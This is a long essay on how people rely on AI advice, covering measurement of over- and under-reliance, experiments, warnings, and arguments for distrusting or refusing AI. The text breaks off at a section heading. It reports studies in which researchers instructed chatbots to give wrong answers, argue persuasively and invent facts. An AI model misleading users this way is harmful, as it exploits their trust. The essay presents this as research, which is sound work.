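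Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of counting errors. Sending home a caller with a heart attack is much worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment, and a nurse who follows the AI too often on trivial matters may lose almost nothing. The method's weakness is its benchmark, an ideal judge who knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, given everything visible in the case. When every case is different, researchers can only estimate these probabilities, and treating each result as foreseeable overstates the ideal judge's score. The figure of 900 for the nurse has this fault. If the calls give only partial clues, the best attainable score is below 900 and her true loss is smaller. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they checked them with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

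All these calculations, including the two ratios, require people to give their own answer before they see the advice, which may change how they behave. People answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested, people who had first made their own prediction relied on the advice at a level closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Outside a laboratory, most people see the machine's answer first, and many never form their own.

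### When a check is worth its cost

People can often check an output before accepting or rejecting it. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error and by the chance that the check catches it, exceeds the time, effort or money the check takes.

Suppose a bookkeeper pays invoices that an AI has processed. An error costs 1,000 euros. Checking an invoice costs 10 euros of her time and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of the invoices contain an error, a check saves 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 16 euros on average, so she should check. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check saves only 4 euros, so she should not. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

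The calculation should use the error rate for the kind of output at hand. AI systems are uneven, so the bookkeeper may have good reason to check every invoice in a foreign currency and none of the others. The quality of the check matters just as much. If she asks the same AI to check its own work and it catches only 30% of its errors, the check saves 6 euros at an error rate of 2% and is no longer worth 10 euros. The loss should include harm to other people, which is easy to leave out.

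Only some explanations make an AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can confirm the answer by following the line. Suppose it instead says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to that exit. The explanation may be clear and accurate, but the user still has to work out the paths to the other two exits, which is nearly all the work of checking.

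People already seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would be embarrassing, as in an email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026), based on interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, reports that users check AI answers selectively. They considered sources crucial but worried about the effort of verifying them.

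The rule undervalues checking because it ignores that checks can reveal a change in the error rate. A bookkeeper who stops checking because the error rate is 0.5% has no way of noticing when a new version raises it to 3%. A small random sample is therefore worth checking even when no single check is justified on its own. Someone who checks on behalf of thousands of users can also justify checks that none of them would make alone.

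### Where the definitions strain

All of this assumes that a right answer exists and that somebody eventually learns it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a man asks a chatbot whether to quit his job to care for his father, his decision does not fit any row of the nurse's table.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose looking at outcomes in such cases. Under this proposal, people over-rely if they rely on a language model and do not achieve what they wanted. They under-rely if they fail without the model but would have succeeded by relying on it. Researchers might have to wait days or weeks to learn the outcome.

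The proposal brings back the problem of hindsight, since good advice can end badly. It also treats the two errors differently. The man under-relies only if the chatbot would have helped, but he over-relies whenever he follows it and is unhappy afterwards, even if he would have been unhappy either way. Adding the condition that he could have done better would fix this in theory, but nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out. A more modest approach is to test the parts of the advice that can be wrong. For example, there may be no right answer to whether he should leave his job, but there is one to how much unpaid leave his employer has to grant him.

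Open-ended text poses a different problem because people seldom accept or reject it whole. Someone who asks for a draft speech may keep the structure, cut a joke, rewrite the ending and then ask for another version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the draft in its words, sentences and topics. This shows how much people rely on the draft but not whether that reliance is appropriate, since someone who copies an excellent speech gets the same score as someone who copies one full of false claims. Researchers can get closer to measuring appropriate reliance by planting errors in a draft and counting how many survive. Even this misses how the conversation influenced what the speaker chose to talk about, and the speaker may have had no earlier opinion to compare with the final speech.

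Agents act as well as advise, so a user decides what to hand over and may never see the many small choices that follow. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that in most earlier research, a human still made the decision. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students were given five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They often tolerated imperfect work, but not unauthorised actions that other people would see or that could not be undone.

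The checking rule suggests that the students were right. A user can review a draft tomorrow and still correct it, but an irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it, as when an agent asks its user to confirm a payment.

Counting how often people accept an agent's results would also miss some kinds of overreliance. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) lists several, including trusting that another agent has done its part of a job correctly and assuming that an agent will ask for help when it needs it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permission that a user gives for one purpose can gradually extend to others. If someone lets an agent read her email to find a flight booking and it still reads her email a year later, her initial decision to rely on it may be the only one anyone can assess.

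Finally, people use one chatbot for many purposes. Araujo (2025), in *Calibrating trust in communicative AI*, an inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, mentions finding information, getting work done and emotional support, and warns that people can overestimate what these systems can do. A good record in one use is poor evidence about another, as the tenant found when the chatbot that had translated well for her proofread badly. Her ratios for the two tasks could be completely different, and their average would describe neither. An average for a whole country would also change whenever people began to ask different questions, even if nobody's judgement had improved.

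## What experiments show about how people rely on AI

People rely on AI both too much and too little, but the evidence for over-reliance is more direct. Researchers let participants consult an AI that gives wrong answers and count how often they accept them. Most evidence on under-reliance comes from asking people whether they would prefer a human, which is a weaker guide to what they do. Both errors depend heavily on whether people find out afterwards which answer was right.

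### Following wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that put six questions to 3,132 people, such as what colour the team's uniform is in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult a language model, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so the model made them up.

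In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up right answers they would have given without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

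Paying for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Every question included a reminder of these terms. Among people with the AI, payment raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. At the higher rates, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now does in many search engines, and the results were much the same.

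The participants may not have been unreasonable. By Fok and Weld's standard, people should follow an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. Many participants had presumably found chatbots good at factual questions, and nobody told them that this one was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

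Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether an AI was right about questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first of three studies, 359 people answered seven questions of this type, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

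People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with it got 71% right when it had the correct answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Indiscriminate acceptance would have made those two rates equal, so the 13-point gap suggests that people were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

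Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a machine part of a task while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. More than half of the answers people gave without the chatbot were wrong, so some people who followed its wrong answers would have made the same mistake unaided. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

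In the third study, with 450 people, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. The study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

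Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback by itself. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer after that conversation.

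| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The other two come from an experiment with 420 students, about half of whom talked to the model while the rest saw only a one-line hint. In that experiment, the researchers assigned feedback at random. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged about 95%.

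When people got no feedback, a model that had always been wrong was no less persuasive. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally in the final conversation.

Feedback let students discount a bad model, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Two-thirds of the confident students who had seen the model get four answers right then gave up a correct answer on its advice. This is a serious problem with systems whose competence is uneven, because a good record on some questions is weak evidence that the next answer will be right.

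People did not need such a record to start trusting the model. In a fourth experiment, with adults from the general population, OpenAI's GPT-5 won over 83% of those who disagreed with it during the first conversation, while human advisers won over 50%. These figures show how far people can be led, but everyday use is probably less alarming because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions.

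### Preferring a human

Hundreds of studies have tested whether people prefer a human or an AI to do something. To combine the results, researchers convert each one into an effect size, which puts differences measured in various ways on a common scale. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose people rate human advice at 5.5 and AI advice at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1. Then *d* is 0.5, and if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of human advice will be higher than one of AI advice about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

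*AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27, or about 58% on the scale above). MIT Sloan's examples are forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's period. If either condition was missing, people preferred humans, and more strongly (*d* = −0.50).

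Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found that consumers were, on average, mildly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21). They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

However, people may not rely on the adviser they say they prefer. A patient may prefer a human doctor and still follow an AI's advice at night, when no doctor is available. In the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis, the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. Even when a study records behaviour, choosing a human over an AI is under-reliance only if the AI was right and would have improved the result. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that researchers cannot tell from use alone whether people are using good judgement. They have to compare behaviour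 with evidence of how well the system performs.

Some experiments measure under-reliance directly, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of financial decisions and an AI whose advice was always sound. Participants never learned whether their choices were good. When the AI advised on every decision, participants who rated their own financial skill highly switched from a poor choice to its recommendation 57% of the time early on and 41% later. This group was small and the fall could be chance, but if it is real, people can become less willing to follow advice even when it is always sound.

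### Whether people and AI do better together

Because people trust AI both too much and too little, adding a person to an AI may not improve its decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them before chatbots were in wide use. On average, people with an AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

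Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which was better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, combining them produced a gain when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

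Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The number of AI errors there are to catch probably contributes too, as it did for the nurse who had fewer to catch once her AI improved.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did somewhat better (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes concerned creative work, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was clear.

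Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

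People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone in studies with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and worse in studies without it (*g* = −0.17), but either effect could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The combination then did clearly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and probably better with it (*g* = 0.30). Berger and colleagues think that explanations mainly help people who can find out whether the AI was right. This is plausible, because people who never learn the outcome can't tell whether a convincing explanation is also a good one.

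None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jones and colleagues did assign it at random, and it changed which models people relied on. Their experiment supports the explanation, though it wasn't designed to test whether a person and an AI could do better together than either alone.

### Warnings, declining to answer and forced pauses

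Companies often display a notice that their AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on ways to make users check AI answers and reports that general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. Jones and colleagues also told their students that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. Among unsure students who received no feedback, 89% still sided with a model that had been wrong four times in a row.

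A general warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so at best it makes people a little more reluctant to accept either. It cannot help them decide which answers to accept, and poor decisions of this kind accounted for most of the loss in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that disclaimers may even increase trust in the system, because users may stop noticing them or take them as a sign of honesty.

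More specific information worked better. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in three kinds of task, people caught more errors and relied on AI more appropriately when they had a description of where the system tended to fail. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

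Designers can also have a system withhold advice in some cases. Wolczynski and colleagues told some participants that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, and it then withheld advice on two of the eight decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Participants who rated their own skill highly accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, acceptance was 68% rather than 73%, a difference that could be chance. Those who rated their skill highly also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, which may be why they accepted more of its later advice.

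In this experiment the AI stayed silent at random and was never wrong when it responded, so the result concerns only under-reliance. The more obvious reason for a system to decline to answer is to avoid being wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest this could matter a good deal, since people without an AI got about three times as many film questions right as people with one that always answered. But a system can only do this if it can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

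A third approach makes people stop before they accept an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this "cognitive forcing" with other methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues studied decisions about nutrition. Some participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has some reason not to use them.

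Extra time alone seems to do little to stop people from following wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second study, people with 30 seconds per question followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people with unlimited time followed 75%. Having people answer first doesn't always prevent undue influence either. In Jones and colleagues' study, all the students answered first, and the model still changed students' minds. A pause presumably helps only if people use it to think or check, and if they know enough for that to be useful.

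Of these remedies, feedback has the strongest evidence. With feedback, an always-wrong model misled confident students 21% of the time, down from 48%. Feedback is also the hardest remedy to build into a product, because a company that knew the right answer could have the system give it.

### What carries over to present use

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three more advanced models, the models often answered correctly, but all three failed the hardest question. Someone who accepts everything a chatbot writes will therefore come to less harm than the participants did. But people may be no better at noticing the errors that remain. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were easier to mislead after the model had been right four times, and today's users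 have often seen a chatbot be right hundreds of times.

Better models also change what to expect from human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found that on tasks where AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse, on average, than the AI's alone. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more tasks fall into this group. The size of the loss may well have changed since 2023, and people in the experiments seldom had a chance to learn. The finding is still a reason to test whether a human check improves decisions before depending on it.

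Laboratory tasks are short and have known answers, and mistakes cost participants a few cents. Irlenbusch notes that such experiments are good at isolating causes but may not reflect behaviour elsewhere, while field experiments are more realistic but their results may hold only for the organisation or platform studied. In one study closer to ordinary use, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios with a language model's help. They identified the relevant conditions no more often than people using whatever they normally would, and less often than the models did alone, because much of the models' knowledge was lost in the conversation.

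Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for cases where people had relied on a system without adequate checking, and they chart such cases from 2015 to 2025. Records of harm cannot be used to measure how common over-reliance is, because nobody files a report when a chatbot's advice turns out well, or when someone ignores good advice and never learns how much it would have helped.

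Everyday use of AI probably differs most from laboratory experiments in the feedback people get. Jones and colleagues observe that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and have many causes. Everyday use therefore resembles the experiments without feedback, in which a model that was always wrong persuaded people as often as one that was always right.

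## Reasoned distrust and refusal

Experiments on reliance count every rejection of a correct AI answer as a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people also refuse AI because they distrust whoever is using it or want a person to do the job. A more accurate system would not change their minds, and they may be right to refuse.

### Three reasons for saying no

Suppose the nurse on the telephone advice line once saw the AI make an absurd mistake about a sprained ankle. She has misjudged a working system and ignored its advice ever since, even on chest pain, where it is more accurate than she is.

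In a thesis, Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a Dutch welfare claimant who describes benefits as a trap that people leave more damaged than they entered. Ceylan wants citizens to see every file and note the municipality keeps on them. Ceylan distrusts the municipality rather than objecting to error rates, and would have the same reasons to distrust any software the municipality bought.

A person can trust an AI and its maker and still refuse to use it. For example, a man may write the speech for his mother's funeral himself, even though he knows a chatbot would write a better one, because he thinks the speech should come from him. Trotta (2025) makes a similar argument about science in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*. Trotta thinks AI offers much promise, but would restrain its use in research because academia exists to advance knowledge for humans.

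One can tell these people apart by changing one circumstance at a time. The nurse should change her mind if she sees her own record beside the AI's on a few hundred past calls. Ceylan might accept the same software from an advice centre that used it to find unpaid benefits. The son would write his own speech no matter how good the chatbot was or who ran it.

Surveys can roughly separate doubts about AI's performance from ethical objections to its use. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% when they imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than a human. Doubts about performance therefore explain much of the resistance. But respondents still rejected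 automation in the other 42%, so Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) seems too simple in attributing the resistance to such doubts rather than to ethical objections. Some respondents, however, may not have believed that the AI would be better.

Questions about principle need different wording from questions about results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. According to the paper, this question cannot detect opposition that depends on results. To detect it, researchers would have to vary how well a weapon performs or how many civilians it harms.

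Behaviour alone is a poor guide to people's reasons. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed fewer recommendations, and did worse work, when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. An observer might have thought they distrusted the system, but they were worried about how they looked to the evaluator. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey that put the figure at 29%. But the survey counted using unauthorised AI tools as sabotage, and people who use those tools are hardly rejecting AI.

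### The argument for healthy distrust

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) defends people in Ceylan's position. It defines healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI. In its example, a health insurer uses a system to predict customers' illnesses, then raises premiums or declines cover. Even if independent agencies have certified the system in every respect, a customer can have good reason to distrust it, because overestimating the risk makes the insurer more money.

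The argument starts from the premise that people are affected by how an organisation uses a system as well as by how well the system performs. A certificate for the system does not show that the organisation's interests match theirs. If they have good reason to think the organisation's use of the system conflicts with their autonomy or their justified interests, distrust is appropriate. So a system can meet every technical requirement and still deserve some people's distrust. If trustworthiness includes the people responsible for a system, as it should, the insurer's system was never fully trustworthy.

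Paaßen and colleagues add a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who calls a possible harm a risk for those whose decision may cause it and a danger for those who merely suffer it. By adopting the system, the insurer takes a risk and exposes its customers to a danger. Luhmann holds that only people who take a risk can trust, so it makes little sense to ask the customers for trust.

The insurer example also contains another kind of reason, that a machine should perhaps never make such important decisions. This reason would apply even to an insurer with no interest in profit, so it is a ground for refusal rather than distrust. A better insurer would remove the distrust but leave this reason for refusal in place.

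### An accurate fraud detector

Suppose 10,000 people apply for welfare in a city, and 500 of the applications are fraudulent. A detector flags 450 of these and 190 of the 9,500 honest ones, so it classifies 97.6% of applicants correctly. The city would have to investigate about 9,000 randomly chosen applications to catch as many frauds, and about 8,550 of those would be honest. Honest applicants as a group therefore have reason to welcome the detector. The fraudsters do not, but only justified interests count in this argument.

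However, the accuracy figure does not show who the 190 wrongly flagged people are. Suppose 1,000 of the honest applicants are immigrants, and 150 of them are wrongly flagged. An honest immigrant then has a 15% chance of being investigated, compared with about 0.5% for other honest applicants, and the detector is still right 97.6% of the time.

The consequences of a flag matter too. A flag does little harm if it only leads an official to reread the file, but if the city stops payment during the review, someone may miss the rent. The city could also use the same records to find people who receive less than it owes them. If it looks only for overpayments, an honest applicant may fairly conclude that it is not acting in her interest.

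So the argument holds even if the detector is accurate, but each of its points can be checked. If the city shows that errors fall evenly, keeps paying people while it investigates and also looks for underpayments, an honest applicant's distrust should weaken. Paaßen and colleagues are more lenient towards distrust. They think the insurer's incentive to overcharge can justify it even if the insurer does not overcharge. An incentive is a good reason to demand evidence, but distrust that does not change in response to good evidence is hard to distinguish from prejudice.

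Amsterdam built a system of this kind, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city spent three years on it, aimed to make its reasons visible and reduce bias, and sought advice from a council of citizens and interest groups. The pilot ran from April to August 2023. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that the system still flagged immigrants, women and parents disproportionately, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists it as out of use. An applicant who distrusted Smart Check from the start would have been right but could hardly have proved it at the time.

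Benefit claimants are warier than other people of letting AI decide benefit claims. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the United States and Britain who should make these decisions, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the two were equally fast and accurate, the British average was 45, slightly in favour of the public servant. Over a range of speeds and error rates, claimants scored about six points lower than non-claimants in both countries. In Britain, telling people they could appeal to a human made no difference to these preferences.

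A six-point gap is small, and the survey cannot show whether it comes from distrust of the state or from doubts about the stated accuracy. The more useful finding is probably that non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed benefits may well make the same error.

Distrust does not help much if people cannot act on it. Paaßen and colleagues concede that a welfare office may leave applicants no choice but to accept a result they distrust. They also concede that distrust can delay useful systems, but reply that AI's record of discrimination and surveillance justifies taking time to deliberate. But delay also hurts claimants, who are waiting for money, and this is another reason to ask them instead of guessing.

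### The case for refusal

Shah, Stroupe and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, want schools to treat refusal as a legitimate option. They define it as protecting a place and its people by keeping out a technology that can reasonably be expected to do more harm than good. Their main evidence is historical. Thomas Edison said in 1913 that silent films would soon replace books in schools, and later inventions also tended to bring little improvement despite much excitement. In a 2012 project, undergraduates struggling with mathematics who took online courses passed less often than a control group. Medical researchers test a new drug for years before general use, whereas schools usually adopt a technology before questioning it.

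The refusals they recommend are often modest. Teachers can tell students that not using a technology is a legitimate choice. If a district orders teachers to attend an AI company's training, the teachers can first investigate whether the product solves any problem they have. A superintendent can run a small trial instead of signing a long contract. Good evidence would end much of this caution, but not the son's refusal to let a chatbot write his speech.

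Some academics object more strongly. Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, compare AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which society adopted uncritically and came to regret. Two of them, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, add in Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary* that AI often enters classrooms without proper debate or consent, and that AI companies fund much of the research on AI. They also fear that students who learn through automation will be helpless when it fails. An open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asks Dutch universities to reconsider their financial ties to AI companies.

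The Radboud researchers also said that AI could not produce academic work of real quality, a claim the Navier–Stokes proof has since refuted. But their worry about skills does not depend on AI doing poor work, and it may become more pressing as AI improves, because students have less reason to practise what a machine already does well.

People sometimes refuse AI in the hope that others will do the same. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), several job seekers chose not to use AI in their search because they preferred that employers not use it to screen them. The study treats this as a deliberate ethical stance, but notes that not everyone is equally free to take it. Sighted people who do without AI tools keep full access to application systems, while blind people may be rejecting tools that were never fully accessible to them.

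One job seeker's refusal is unlikely to change employers' behaviour, which is a reason to organise. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) classifies organised efforts under the four verbs of its title. It argues that calling technology inevitable makes it seem to advance independently of people. These efforts need not all reject AI. Shah and colleagues mention a project in which Indigenous people in New Zealand use machine learning to sustain the Māori language, which would presumably count as reclaiming.

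The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, are the standard example of a community that decides together about technology. Each local congregation agrees on its rules. Many forbid members to own a car but let them ride in one, or keep the telephone out of the house but allow one in a shed nearby. Although they know that cars and telephones work, they ask what owning one would do to the family and the congregation, so they can allow a technology for some uses and not for others. The arrangement is hard on dissenters, since congregations may shun baptised members who persist in breaking the rules. It also depends on a shared idea of how to live, which a modern city lacks, although a school or a profession may have enough of one to decide in a similar way.

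### Whether refusal is an illusion

Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025) objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical, although people can use it as critically as they would a journal article. Downes (2025) thinks Guest and colleagues have the wrong target and would do better to defend the universities' values directly than to attack AI. Times Higher Education's *I was wrong. Universities don’t fear AI. They fear self-reflection* accepts that the harms are serious but argues that universities which disengage let outsiders take the lead.

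Vivancos (2026), who heads a company in Madrid, goes further in *We must integrate human training and AI collaboration capacities*, calling resistance to AI an illusion of choice and comparing it to resisting the evolution of language. Vivancos argues that even hermits will benefit from weather forecasts and emergency services that use AI. Vivancos expects societies that hold out to fall behind until economic collapse, the loss of talented people and security threats force them to adapt, when they will only be able to follow others.

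The hermits show that nobody can escape every effect of AI, but that does not mean anyone has to use it for a particular purpose. Many countries banned smoking in offices and trains even though it had been common there. Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation* quotes Guest and colleagues making this comparison, though it argues that abstinence fails. Shah and colleagues agree that the spread of AI through society is virtually impossible to stop, but still think a school may keep it out. Vivancos fears that mental skills will weaken from disuse and so recommends doing creative work without AI.

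His prediction about costs is harder to answer. A translator who refuses AI may lose clients to one who doesn't, and at some point refusing could become unsustainable for anyone. But how hard it is to refuse depends partly on what institutions do. People can refuse an automated benefits system only if the office keeps a staffed counter. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that AI can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to choose. If so, societies have reason to protect that ability, and the warning doesn't support the view that resistance is pointless.

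Refusal can also harm people who did not choose it. A professor who keeps AI out of a course may protect most students' writing but deprive a student with dyslexia of a useful aid. Defenders of refusal say little about such cases.

### Whether the middle path assumes adoption

Shah and colleagues argue that positions that sound neutral between trusting and rejecting AI, such as advice to trust it neither too much nor too little, usually are not neutral. They use the term "critical optimism" for a view that lists a technology's harms and proposes safeguards but never seriously considers keeping it out. They quote a university syllabus that accuses technology companies of outright theft of labour, warns that their models make up facts, and then encourages students to use the models.

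Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026), in *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism*, find a similar pattern in around forty guidelines, mostly from European universities. The institutions admit the harms, promote AI anyway and leave responsible use to individual users. Because the study picks out passages to illustrate the pattern, it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

The charge is fair against the usual measures of appropriate reliance, which only assess what a person does after seeing a machine's output. A government that tried only to improve these scores could never discover that a task should stay with people.

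This criticism is less fair when applied to a society whose institutions check whether to rely on AI for a given task and can decide not to. Even there, testers who measure only accuracy will miss whether the task should be done at all. Accuracy tests can't determine whether a city should search its poorest residents' records for fraud, so the people affected need a way to object to the task itself as well as to the results.

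Until there is evidence, somebody has to choose a default. Shah and colleagues would start from caution, while *Times Higher Education* would have universities explore AI in every part of their work. The default should probably depend on who bears the harm and whether they can undo it. That would mean more caution in schools, where a child cannot easily repeat a lost year, than for a tenant who tries a chatbot on her own letters and can stop at any time.

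A middle path therefore need not assume adoption, though in practice it often does. One sign that an institution is not assuming it is that it has turned a system down before, or can at least say beforehand what result would make it do so. Conversely, Shah and colleagues ask people who refuse what evidence would convince them to stop refusing. The son can reply that nothing would and owes nobody a better answer, but a city that refuses a fraud detector does, because its residents pay for the investigations and honest applicants may face more of them.

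## How institutions check machine outputs for everyone else

A city deciding whether to adopt a fraud detector has to rely on somebody's findings about it, and few residents could produce such findings themselves. People who take the lift in a block of flats can likewise depend on it without inspecting the cable, because an inspector tests it, the owner is liable if it falls, and tenants can report a strange noise. Anyone who thinks the inspector was wrong can complain to the authority that licensed him. Testing, liability, error reporting and the chance to contest a result can also let people depend on machine outputs they cannot check themselves, though each of these safeguards can fail.

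### The four functions and how they fail

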